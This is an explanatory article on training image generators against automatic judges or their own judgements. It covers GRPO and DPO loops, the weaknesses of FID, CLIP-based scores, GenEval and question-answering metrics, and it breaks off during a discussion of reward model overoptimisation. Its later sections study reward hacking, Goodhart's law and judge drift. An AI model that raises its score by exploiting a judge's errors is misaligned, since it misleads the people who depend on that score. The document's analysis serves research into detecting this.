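# Image generators trained on their own judgements: real improvement or the judge's preferences

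## How an image generator learns from a judge instead of from people

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it again, more briefly, so that its pictures follow prompts more closely or look better. This second stage needs some measure of which pictures are good. People can provide it by rating pictures, but a useful set contains hundreds of thousands of ratings, so researchers have looked for ways to have a model do the rating. The generator makes pictures, a model called the judge scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. In some versions the judge is the generator itself.

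The score then usually goes up, because the training is designed to raise it. The pictures may have become better, or they may only have moved closer to whatever the judge scores highly, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### One round of the loop

Each training round starts with a prompt, such as "four giraffes by a lake". The generator draws a group of pictures for it, each from different random noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with public weights, to draw 24 pictures per prompt.

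Next the judge gives every picture a number, the reward. Some rewards come from a simple formula. For prompts that ask for a certain number of objects, Liu and colleagues ran an object detector over the picture and set the reward to $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number in the picture. A picture with three giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 0.75. Other rewards come from a large network whose rule nobody can write down. The loop is the same in both cases. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic version in ten numbered lines, and the judge's scoring is one of them.

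The third step changes the generator, and for that it helps to know what there is to change. Diffusion models, the older design, learn to undo noise that a fixed procedure adds to an image little by little. Flow-matching models, which include Stable Diffusion 3.5, do something similar by a more direct route. Take a training image $x_0$ and a sample of pure noise $x_1$, and blend them:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1 .$$

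The network receives the blend and the value of $t$ and learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, $x_1-x_0$. To draw a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps until it reaches $t=0$. The caption influences the prediction at every step. "Updating the generator" means adjusting the weights of this network, or often just a small set of extra weights added to it.

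Reinforcement learning requires the probability of each sampling step before it can make that step more or less probable, but an ordinary flow-matching sampler is deterministic once it has its starting noise. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding fresh noise at every step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Each step then becomes a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to compute. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training to save time. The ten-step images that the judge scores have colour drift and blurred detail, but this doesn't matter much because the update uses only how the images compare with one another.

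The comparison is where GRPO comes in. The name stands for group relative policy optimisation, and the method turns the raw scores of a group into *advantages*:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

$R_i$ is the score of picture $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose a judge scores four pictures of giraffes 8, 6, 5 and 1. The mean is 5. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0 and 16, which average 6.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.55.

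| Picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 1.18 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −4 | −1.57 |

Training makes the steps that led to A much more probable and those that led to B slightly more probable. The largest change is to the steps that led to D, which become less probable, while C has no effect. The judge scores only the finished picture, so every denoising step of a picture gets the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes. Training therefore penalizes a step that ruined the third giraffe's neck just as much as a step that did nothing wrong.

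If the scores were instead 5.03, 5.01, 5.00 and 4.96, the advantages would be exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of a few hundredths, which may be only noise in the judge, into a full-sized update to the weights. The absolute level of the scores has no effect either, so training reinforces the highest-scoring picture even in a group of four bad ones. The update depends only on how the judge orders and spaces the pictures, not on how good they are.

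Two brakes limit how far one update can go. For each step, GRPO computes the ratio $r$ between its probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that drew the picture, and then maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}} .$$

The clipping removes any gain from moving $r$ more than $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the rewarded direction. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from where it started.

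Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of pictures instead of advantages. For each prompt, it takes one preferred and one rejected picture and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen reference copy of the generator. The pairs can come from a judge's scores. In a comparison run, Liu and colleagues used the highest-scoring picture in each group as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

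The updated generator then makes new pictures for the next round. In Liu and colleagues' runs, DPO did better when they updated the model that made the pictures every 40 training steps than when the original generator made them all, though GRPO beat both versions. A separate, frozen judge applies the same standard to each new batch, but if the judge shares weights with the generator, each update can change the judge too.

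### How far the judge stands from the generator

Judges differ most usefully in how much they have in common with the generator they score.

One method uses the generator's own denoising error as the score, so it needs no second model. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) adds noise to a finished picture and measures how accurately the generator recovers that noise. A small error counts as high self-confidence and earns a high reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) mathematically analyses a close counterpart in language models, where the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model assigns to it.

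A judge slightly more separate from the generator is the understanding part of a unified multimodal model, which both interprets and generates images. This part can answer a question about the picture, such as "are there four giraffes?", and the answer becomes the score. It shares weights with the part that generates images, so it still counts as the generator's own judge, but it does a different job from denoising.

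Related judges come next. These are separate models that share a base model, training data or model family with the generator. The judges least related to the generator are separate models that learned from human ratings of images. PickScore, one of these preference scores, learned from people's choices between two pictures made from the same prompt. Object detectors and programs that read the lettering in a picture are also in this group, though they check facts and don't use ratings of taste.

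Distance between the judge and the generator matters because the two may otherwise share the same errors. Suppose a gap in the training data leads a generator to draw hands with six fingers. A judge with the same weights, or one that learned from the same data, may well score six fingers as highly as five. A more distant judge makes errors too, and may even be a poor judge overall, but there is less reason to expect its errors to match the generator's.

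A judge that is separate from the generator can still depend on people's choices. Papers in this field often describe training as free of human labels, which can mean either that it uses no preference data or only that it uses no new human labels. Kim and Cho's denoising reward uses no preference data in the second stage of training, only a list of prompts. When the judge is a preference score, training needs no new labels, but the judge itself was trained on a large number of old ones. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes one evaluator trained on 798,090 human choices over 433,760 pairs of images. The second version of Pick-a-Pic, the public collection of preferences that PickScore's developers released, holds about 900,000 training pairs on some 58,000 prompts, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization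 in Diffusion Models* (2025). Those people chose between pictures that existed at the time, so the judge has to extrapolate to the newly trained generator's pictures, which nobody has rated.

### What would count as better

Real quality here means that people would prefer the generator's pictures, or confirm them as correct, on prompts it wasn't trained on, since a generator can improve on its training prompts without improving on any others.

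A good image meets several criteria. Fidelity to the prompt, such as whether the picture shows four giraffes by a lake, is the easiest to check. Realism means the picture is free of distortions and impossible anatomy, and appeal means people like looking at it. Kim and Cho describe the criteria for a good image as numerous and only weakly aligned, and say their importance shifts from one prompt to another. This seems right, since a textbook diagram and a film poster need different things.

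Training can raise the score it targets while damaging other aspects of an image. Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. Accuracy reached 95% with or without the KL penalty, so it did not reflect the penalty's effect on image quality. An automatic quality score based on visual distortion fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it.

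Diversity is a property of a set of pictures, so a judge that scores pictures one at a time cannot detect its loss. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, the automatic quality measures did not decline, but the outputs converged on one style and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers adapted the self-judging loop for image generators from work on language models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Meta's language model Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each instruction and scored them itself out of five. The best and worst answers became a DPO pair. The trained model then repeated the process, so both the writer and the judge changed each round.

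With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the second model in the series beat the first in 55.5% of head-to-head comparisons and lost in 11.7%, and the third beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. But the average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters or tokens (the paper doesn't say which), and Yuan and colleagues point out that longer answers tend to get higher marks. The researchers also rated answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and they too favoured the later models. They left open whether reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors, could occur in their set-up.

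Despite the name "self-rewarding", most of the judge's improvement came from human data. Yuan and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only where the scores agreed with human rankings. Adding the judging examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings on pairs of answers from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding then raised it to 81.7%. Later work also had the model judge its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics.

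El Ghazouali, Gucciardi and Michelucci (2024) made an early attempt to apply the idea to images in *Class-Conditional Self-Reward Mechanism for Improved Text-to-Image Models*. They reasoned that an image generator cannot judge its own work because it can only make images, so their "self-reward" method uses two outside models as the judge. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated ten pictures for each of 200 prompts about elephants and giraffes. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, answered ten questions about each picture, most of them yes-or-no questions about realism, anatomy and match to the prompt. An object detector then chose among the top-scoring pictures, picking the one in which it detected the animal with the highest confidence. The researchers fine-tuned the generator only on the pictures chosen this way.

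In the worked example, LLaVA gave nine of the ten pictures a 7 or an 8, and four tied for first place, so the detector's confidence score decided the winner. That score is higher when the animal is large, clear and typical. Those traits may suit a picture of a giraffe, but they are a narrow measure of quality.

The evidence of improvement is also thin. According to the abstract, performance is "at least 60% better" than that of existing models, but in the body of the paper the win rates are close to 50%, and the overall figure of 70% includes ties. All of these figures are based on CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text, on 50 prompts similar to the training ones. CLIP score was at least a held-out judge, since it wasn't used to choose the training pictures. No human raters compared the results.

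The loop can also run without changing the image generator. In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes in both text and images, to rewrite a user's short prompt into an elaborate one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a picture from each of eight rewrites. The same vision-language model scored the pictures for aesthetics, likely human preference and match to the original prompt, and the best and worst rewrites formed a DPO pair. Stable Diffusion's weights stayed fixed, so any change in the pictures came from the wording of the prompts.

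After two rounds, the pictures scored 6.59 on a separate aesthetic measure, against 5.50 for the users' original prompts. PickScore rose only slightly, from 20.74 to 20.86, and CLIP score fell from 0.27 to 0.24. The wording of the rewritten prompts may explain these results. Their most frequent words were "fantasy" (2,291 times) and "intricate" (2,146). A request for a landscape of Rome in 2456 was rewritten as a science-fiction scene in the style of several named artists.

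Most of the judge's improvement again came from human data. Before training, the vision-language model agreed with people's choices in a Pick-a-Pic test 48.0% of the time, which is about chance for a choice between two pictures. Supervised training on examples that Yang and colleagues had filtered for agreement with known ratings raised this to 66.1%. The first self-rewarding round raised it to 66.4%.

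Yang and colleagues had twenty volunteers look at two images at a time and pick the more appealing one. The volunteers picked the final model's images most often, and its win rate against the version with supervised training only was about 55%. This is evidence that the images became more appealing, though the gain from the self-rewarding rounds themselves was modest. The test did not measure fidelity, because the volunteers were not asked to judge whether the images matched what the user had requested.

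## What automatic image metrics measure and where they fail

Yang and colleagues' rewritten prompts raised an aesthetic score, barely changed PickScore and lowered CLIP score for the same set of pictures. Such disagreement is normal because the three metrics take different inputs and were trained on different data. Each approximates real quality only under conditions that may not hold during a training loop.

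### FID compares two sets of pictures

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, takes in a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, usually 50,000 of each. A network called Inception-V3, which learned to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection, turns every picture into 2,048 numbers, its features. FID then treats each set of features as a multidimensional bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes how far the curve for the generated pictures ($g$) lies from the curve for the real ones ($r$):

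$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better, and two identical sets score zero. With a single feature, the formula simplifies to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The first term grows when the average generated picture differs from the average real one, and the second grows when the generated pictures vary less or more than the real ones. A generator that produces the same excellent picture of a giraffe every time therefore gets a poor FID.

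FID is not defined for a single picture, so it cannot rank the pictures in a group. The formula also doesn't include the prompts, so randomly shuffling the pictures among the prompts would not change the FID.

Even as a measure of realism, FID depends on Inception's features. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human judgement, using 41 generators, each trained on one of four image collections: small pictures of animals and vehicles, ImageNet, faces, or bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at one picture at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. A generator's pictures counted as more realistic the more often participants mistook them for real ones. Across 207,000 responses, diffusion models were more realistic than generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design, on three of the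 collections and matched them on faces, but FID often ranked the GANs higher.

A trade-off between realism and diversity did not explain the disagreement between FID and people. When Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced FID, the important regions in face pictures were typically outside the face. The disagreement disappeared when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without category labels. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana and colleagues, 2024) also faulted FID for text-to-image generators, but it switched to features from CLIP and dropped the assumption that features follow a bell curve. Stein and colleagues had found a smaller CLIP network less suitable than DINOv2, so the two groups agree more on what is wrong with FID than on how to fix it. Neither replacement takes the prompt into account, which is the larger problem for text-to-image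 work.

### Scores that start from CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. Each network turns its input into a vector. Training pulled the vector of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIPScore takes one picture and one text and measures the angle between their vectors:

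$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(v_{\text{image}},v_{\text{text}}),\,0\big).$$

Many papers leave out the factor and report the cosine itself.

The weakness comes from CLIP's training task. CLIP learns to pick out an image's caption from a batch of unrelated ones, and recognising the nouns is usually enough to do this. The batch seldom contains a second caption with the same words in a different order, so CLIP can do well without learning what the order means. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed in 2023 that CLIP-type models often fail to prefer a correct caption over one with its words rearranged, such as grass eating a horse, and compared this to treating a sentence as a bag of words. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Weixin division, reports that CLIPScore still gives high marks to pictures in which two subjects have swapped colours. CLIPScore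 is therefore least reliable on prompts with several objects, where generators make many of their mistakes.

The LAION aesthetic score uses only CLIP's image encoder. A small network takes the encoder's output vector and predicts how people would rate the picture's looks out of ten. Since the prompt isn't an input, a picture can score higher by departing from the request, as the fantasy landscapes in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have done.

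Preference scores, which learn from people's choices between pictures, take both the prompt and the picture. PickScore and the first two versions of the Human Preference Score (HPS) are CLIP with adjusted weights, while ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text network. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of two pictures, training fits the rule

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} .$$

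The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If picture A scores 1 point higher, people are predicted to choose it 73% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, PickScore rose by 0.12, which corresponds to a prediction of 53% on the scale that papers normally use for PickScore.

The single score also combines every reason people chose a picture, including its colours, anatomy and match to the prompt, so a higher score could come from an improvement in any of them.

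### GenEval and its ageing detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks whether an image shows what the prompt asked for, instead of predicting whether people will like it. It has 553 short prompts of six kinds: one object, two objects, a colour, a count from two to four, a relative position, and two objects with a colour each. An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, first looks for the requested objects. CLIP then classifies each object's colour from a crop with the background masked out, and the coordinates of the detector's boxes are used to calculate whether one object is above or to the left of another. Each image passes or fails, and the score is the share that pass.

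These rules cause some errors. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail because the two boxes overlap too much, and the colour check makes mistakes on objects with holes because the background shows through. Still, when GenEval came out, it agreed with human judgement on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the human annotators were unanimous.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked whether this still held. They generated pictures for all 553 prompts with eight generators, and for six of them also with longer, rewritten prompts. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched its prompt, which came to 23,226 judgements, and the majority decided. These are the results with the original prompts for seven of the generators:

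| Generator | Passed by GenEval (%) | Passed by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human figure for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points below it for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that the generators' pictures changed while the detector stayed the same. For instance, dining tables in COCO usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and the detector labelled a table by the newer generator Bagel as a bench.

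GenEval's error varies between generators, so it changes their ranking. People ranked Gemini first among these generators, but GenEval ranked it behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers often claim progress based on a gain of two or three points on this test. It also leaves little room for improvement, because people judged that the four best generators each passed at least 94.8% of the time with rewritten prompts.

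The gap matters more when GenEval is the reward. People accepted 77.0% of the pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and GenEval only 69.6%, so some correct pictures got no credit. A generator can get more reward by drawing the same objects from angles more like those in COCO, without getting any more prompts right. Liu and colleagues raised the Medium version of the model to 95% on GenEval. That gain is too large for this effect to explain most of it, but nobody has measured how much it does explain.

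A later audit found the same kind of error in other pictures. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a system that checks each picture against a list of requirements and edits or redraws it until it passes. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the 227 pictures from this system that GenEval had rejected, and it accepted 190 (83.7%). It accepted 32 of the 36 pictures that had failed on position, but only 29 of the 41 that had failed on the colour of a single object.

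The audit covered only rejected pictures, so it can't show how often GenEval accepts a wrong one, and 83.7% is not GenEval's overall error rate. The auditor is also a model, and a lenient one would produce the same result. The finding is credible mainly because Kamath and colleagues' human annotators disagreed with GenEval in the same direction.

Some developers no longer treat GenEval as a main measure. In *Boogu-Image-0.1*, the Boogu Team (July 2026) declined to use GenEval or DPG-Bench, which tests long and detailed prompts, as the primary evaluation of its open-weight generators. The team compared six generators' benchmark scores with their positions on LMArena, a public site where people vote between pictures. Of the six, voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, but it ranked only in the middle on both benchmarks. Among the team's own models, one configuration scored 0.92 on GenEval, while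 the stronger model that the team released scored 0.85. The team attributes these mismatches to the tests being far from real use, nearly saturated, and partly present in training data.

The Boogu team's middling GenEval score gives it a motive to dismiss that benchmark, but not DPG-Bench, where all three Boogu versions in the team's table beat GPT-Image-2. The team still used GenEval for one internal purpose, comparing text encoders of different sizes in otherwise near-identical generators. This use is easier to defend because the detector's errors probably affect such similar generators to a similar degree.

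### Asking a model about the picture

Most newer metrics replace the detector with a vision-language model that answers questions. VQAScore asks a single one and uses the probability of the answer:

$$\text{VQAScore}=P\big(\text{“Yes”}\mid\text{image},\ \text{“Does this image show [prompt]?”}\big).$$

This method has an advantage over CLIPScore because the model processes the image and the whole sentence together, including word order. But it gives only one probability for all the requirements in the prompt. TIFA, an older method, uses a language model to split the prompt into separate questions and reports the share that a vision-language model answers correctly.

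Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in Soft-TIFA, the metric for their new benchmark, GenEval 2. The benchmark has 800 prompts, each containing three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, relations or counts). Soft-TIFA uses one question per atom, records the probability of the right answer, and averages the probabilities. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right, while the geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole image is right.

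For the prompt "four blue giraffes" and a picture of three blue giraffes, the model might give a probability of 0.98 to "giraffes", 0.95 to "blue" and 0.10 to "four". The arithmetic mean is 0.68. The geometric mean, $(0.98\times0.95\times0.10)^{1/3}$, is 0.45, so the wrong count lowers the score more. A person who marks the picture as a whole would give it zero.

This probably explains why Soft-TIFA scores are too high. On GenEval 2, people judged 31.0% of Gemini's pictures to be entirely correct, while Soft-TIFA's geometric-mean score was 44.6. For Qwen-Image the figures were 26.8% and 33.8. The gap between the two generators was therefore about four points in the human judgements and nearly eleven in the Soft-TIFA scores.

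Soft-TIFA is modestly better than VQAScore and TIFA at separating correct pictures from incorrect ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a metric scores a random correct picture above a random incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, AUROC was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The human labels behind these figures cover half the benchmark, with one annotator per picture.

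Question-answering metrics drift too. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three generations of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each model, the scores agreed well with people's judgements of generators that predated it, and progressively less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less, perhaps because a narrow question such as "how many giraffes?" depends less on the overall look of a picture. The researchers expect that it could eventually drift too. The same drift may occur during training, even if no newer generators are released, because every update changes the generator.

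Vision-language models have more specific weaknesses. On GenEval 2, they were stricter than people about verbs such as "chasing". Liang and colleagues found that these models often read misspelt lettering as correct and, when asked to deduct points for flaws, gave a large share of pictures a 7 or 8. LLaVA did much the same with nine of the ten pictures in El Ghazouali and colleagues' example. A picture may also satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unnatural.

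Scores also vary by chance, because a generator produces different pictures from different random seeds. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of self-improving generators, estimates this noise in a geometric-mean score at about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein with one picture per prompt. Generating four pictures per prompt halves the noise. With only one, a two-point gain may be due to chance.

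### Agreement with people, one pair at a time

WeGenBench compares several of these metrics directly. For each of 2,000 prompts, Liang and colleagues took two pictures by different generators from a pool of sixteen. Human experts chose the better-looking picture and, in a separate task, the one that matched the prompt better. The metrics then scored the same pairs. In the table, the pair figure is the metric's agreement with the experts on individual pairs, where 0.50 is chance. The correlation compares the metric's ranking of the sixteen generators with the human ranking, and the last column shows how many places, on average, the metric misplaced a generator.

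| Metric | Human question | Pairs | Rank correlation | Places off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | looks | 0.51 | 0.05 | 5.25 |
| HPSv2 | looks | 0.54 | 0.24 | 4.88 |
| HPSv3 | looks | 0.60 | 0.24 | 4.75 |
| Comparison with reference pictures | looks | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| FG-CLIP 2 | match to prompt | 0.63 | 0.58 | 2.81 |
| VQAScore | match to prompt | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| Checklist of questions | match to prompt | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.75 |
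| Step-by-step deductions | match to prompt | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.25 |

Putting sixteen generators in random order would misplace each by 5.3 places on average. ImageReward's ranking misplaced them by 5.25, which is practically no better. The comparison is a little unfair to the preference scores, because the experts judged only looks, while these scores were trained on choices that also depended on the prompt. Even so, a metric used as a stand-in for human preference should rank generators better than chance.

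Besides VQAScore, the three high scorers are Liang and colleagues' own metrics, so an outside test would be welcome. In their metric for looks, a vision-language model compares each picture with some of 180 reference pictures that experts sorted into six quality levels. A picture with worse structure than its reference, such as a distorted limb, cannot get a high grade however attractive it is. For the step-by-step deductions, Liang and colleagues trained the judge on expert reviews, which gives it an advantage over an off-the-shelf model.

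The best metric for looks had an agreement with people of only 0.63 on individual pairs, yet its ranking of the generators correlated with theirs at 0.83. The difference arises because random errors cancel when scores are averaged over hundreds of pictures. A benchmark needs only these averages, but GRPO uses the individual scores. It also compares pictures from the same generator, which probably differ less in quality than pictures from two different generators.

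Random errors in the reward also partly cancel during training, which adds up thousands of small updates, but consistent errors do not, because they push every update in the same direction. For example, Liang and colleagues report that ImageReward often gives high scores to vivid, high-contrast pictures even when the bodies in them are deformed.

### When the metric is also the reward

Before a generator is trained on GenEval, a high score is decent evidence that it follows prompts, because generators normally score well by drawing the right objects. Training on GenEval reinforces anything that raises the score, including images that score well only because the object detector makes a mistake. After that training, a high score is no longer an independent check on the images.

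A second metric helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. CLIPScore, the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore and the first two versions of HPS are all built on CLIP, and GenEval uses CLIP to identify colours. The aesthetic score leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so it cannot recover anything that CLIP's image vector leaves out. PickScore and both versions of HPS adjust the weights, which may repair some of CLIP's errors, but they start with the same errors. If a generator is trained on PickScore and its HPS also rises, that rise is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if the two metrics did not share CLIP.

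The same difficulty arises when a method and its evaluation share a question-answering model. In EPIC, Qwen3-VL-32B turns the prompt into a list of requirements, writes alternative prompts and can overrule some failed checks, though detectors and other tools do most of the checking. Qwen3-VL-32B also answered the questions in some of the evaluations, including one on DrawBench, a varied set of 200 prompts, for which a different model had written the questions. On DrawBench, the geometric-mean score rose from 65.3 for the generator on its own to 77.6 with EPIC, but ImageReward fell from 1.21 to 1.04 and HPSv3 fell from 11.01 to 10.61.

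Mun and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers to compare the DrawBench pictures without knowing which system had made them. Counting ties as half, the volunteers judged EPIC's picture the better match to the prompt in 54.1% of comparisons with the plain generator, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for several comparisons. If 12 more pictures in every hundred had become correct and nothing else had changed, the expected figure would be about 56%. The margin of error runs from 50.1% to 58.0%, so the human result is compatible with the whole gain measured with Qwen3-VL-32B or with almost none of it.

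## Why a judge's score can rise while quality does not

EPIC used its judge only to check and repair finished pictures, but in a training loop the judge's score becomes the target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, and Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some failures of the measure only make the real improvement smaller than the score suggests, while others can make the pictures worse.

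### Four ways a score and quality come apart

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can only observe a metric $M$, so the regulator keeps the cases where $M$ is above some threshold. When an image generator trains on its own judgements, $G$ is real quality and $M$ is the judge's score. The paper describes four mechanisms that can make $M$ a poor guide to $G$. The image examples here are invented.

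In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus random noise. The highest-scoring of 24 giraffe pictures is probably good, but its score probably also benefited from a lucky error, so its quality is lower than the score suggests. Every inexact judge has this problem, but it is fairly mild because selecting for high scores still selects for quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to lower a high score.

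Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the pictures outside the range where the metric was a good guide. Suppose people preferred the more colourful picture in most of the pairs they rated, and none of the pictures was garish. A judge trained on those ratings may learn that more colour is always better. Training the generator on that judge's scores then makes the colours stronger, and the score keeps rising even after the pictures become garish. This is hard to predict, because the judge's rule agreed with most of the ratings available for checking it.

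Causal Goodhart occurs when a generator optimizes a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Skilled photographers often blur the background and also compose their pictures well. A judge that learned from their work may score blurred backgrounds highly because they usually accompany good composition. A generator can then raise its score by blurring every background without improving its composition.

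Adversarial Goodhart requires someone other than the developer who has a different goal. Suppose a website accepts only pictures with a high aesthetic score, and uploaders discover that a faint pattern raises the score of any picture. They add it to poor pictures to get them accepted. A developer who then trains a generator on the site's pictures will also be training it on the pattern. Training could also produce such a pattern by trial and error, without anyone trying to deceive the judge. That would be an extremal failure, because pictures with the pattern are unlike those the judge learned from.

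### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. It compares two policies, which here means two versions of a generator, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Let $J_{\text{judge}}$ be a version's average score and $J_{\text{true}}$ the average real quality of its pictures. The judge is hackable if there is any pair of versions for which

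$$J_{\text{judge}}(\pi)<J_{\text{judge}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score and lower the quality.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves the owner worse off. A reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because cleaning fewer rooms never earns a higher reward.

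That safety depends on the robot not acting at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. It earns an average reward of 0.5, and the owner gets half a clean room on average. If it always cleans the kitchen instead, it earns 0, but the owner gets a whole clean room. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically.

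An image generator is a random policy, since it draws different pictures from different noise. Almost any imperfect judge is therefore hackable in principle. Under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, this means only that there is some pair of versions of the generator in which the judge scores the worse one higher. Training might never reach that worse version, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

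*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what a developer would want to know. It considers only judges whose scores correlate with true reward under a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Such a judge is hackable if the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises its score does worse than the starting policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions.

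The two definitions can give different results for the same training run. Suppose people rate a generator's pictures at 50 before training, 70 halfway through and 60 at the end, while the judge's score rises throughout to its maximum. The judge is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the final version scores higher than the halfway version but is worse, though not under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the final version is still better than the original. The run is still a clear case of over-optimisation, and the developer should have stopped halfway.

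### The rise and fall of quality in language models

Finding the best point to stop would require human ratings at many stages of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which predicts how much people will like a piece of text, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against one of the smaller judges and tracked the gold score.

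They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

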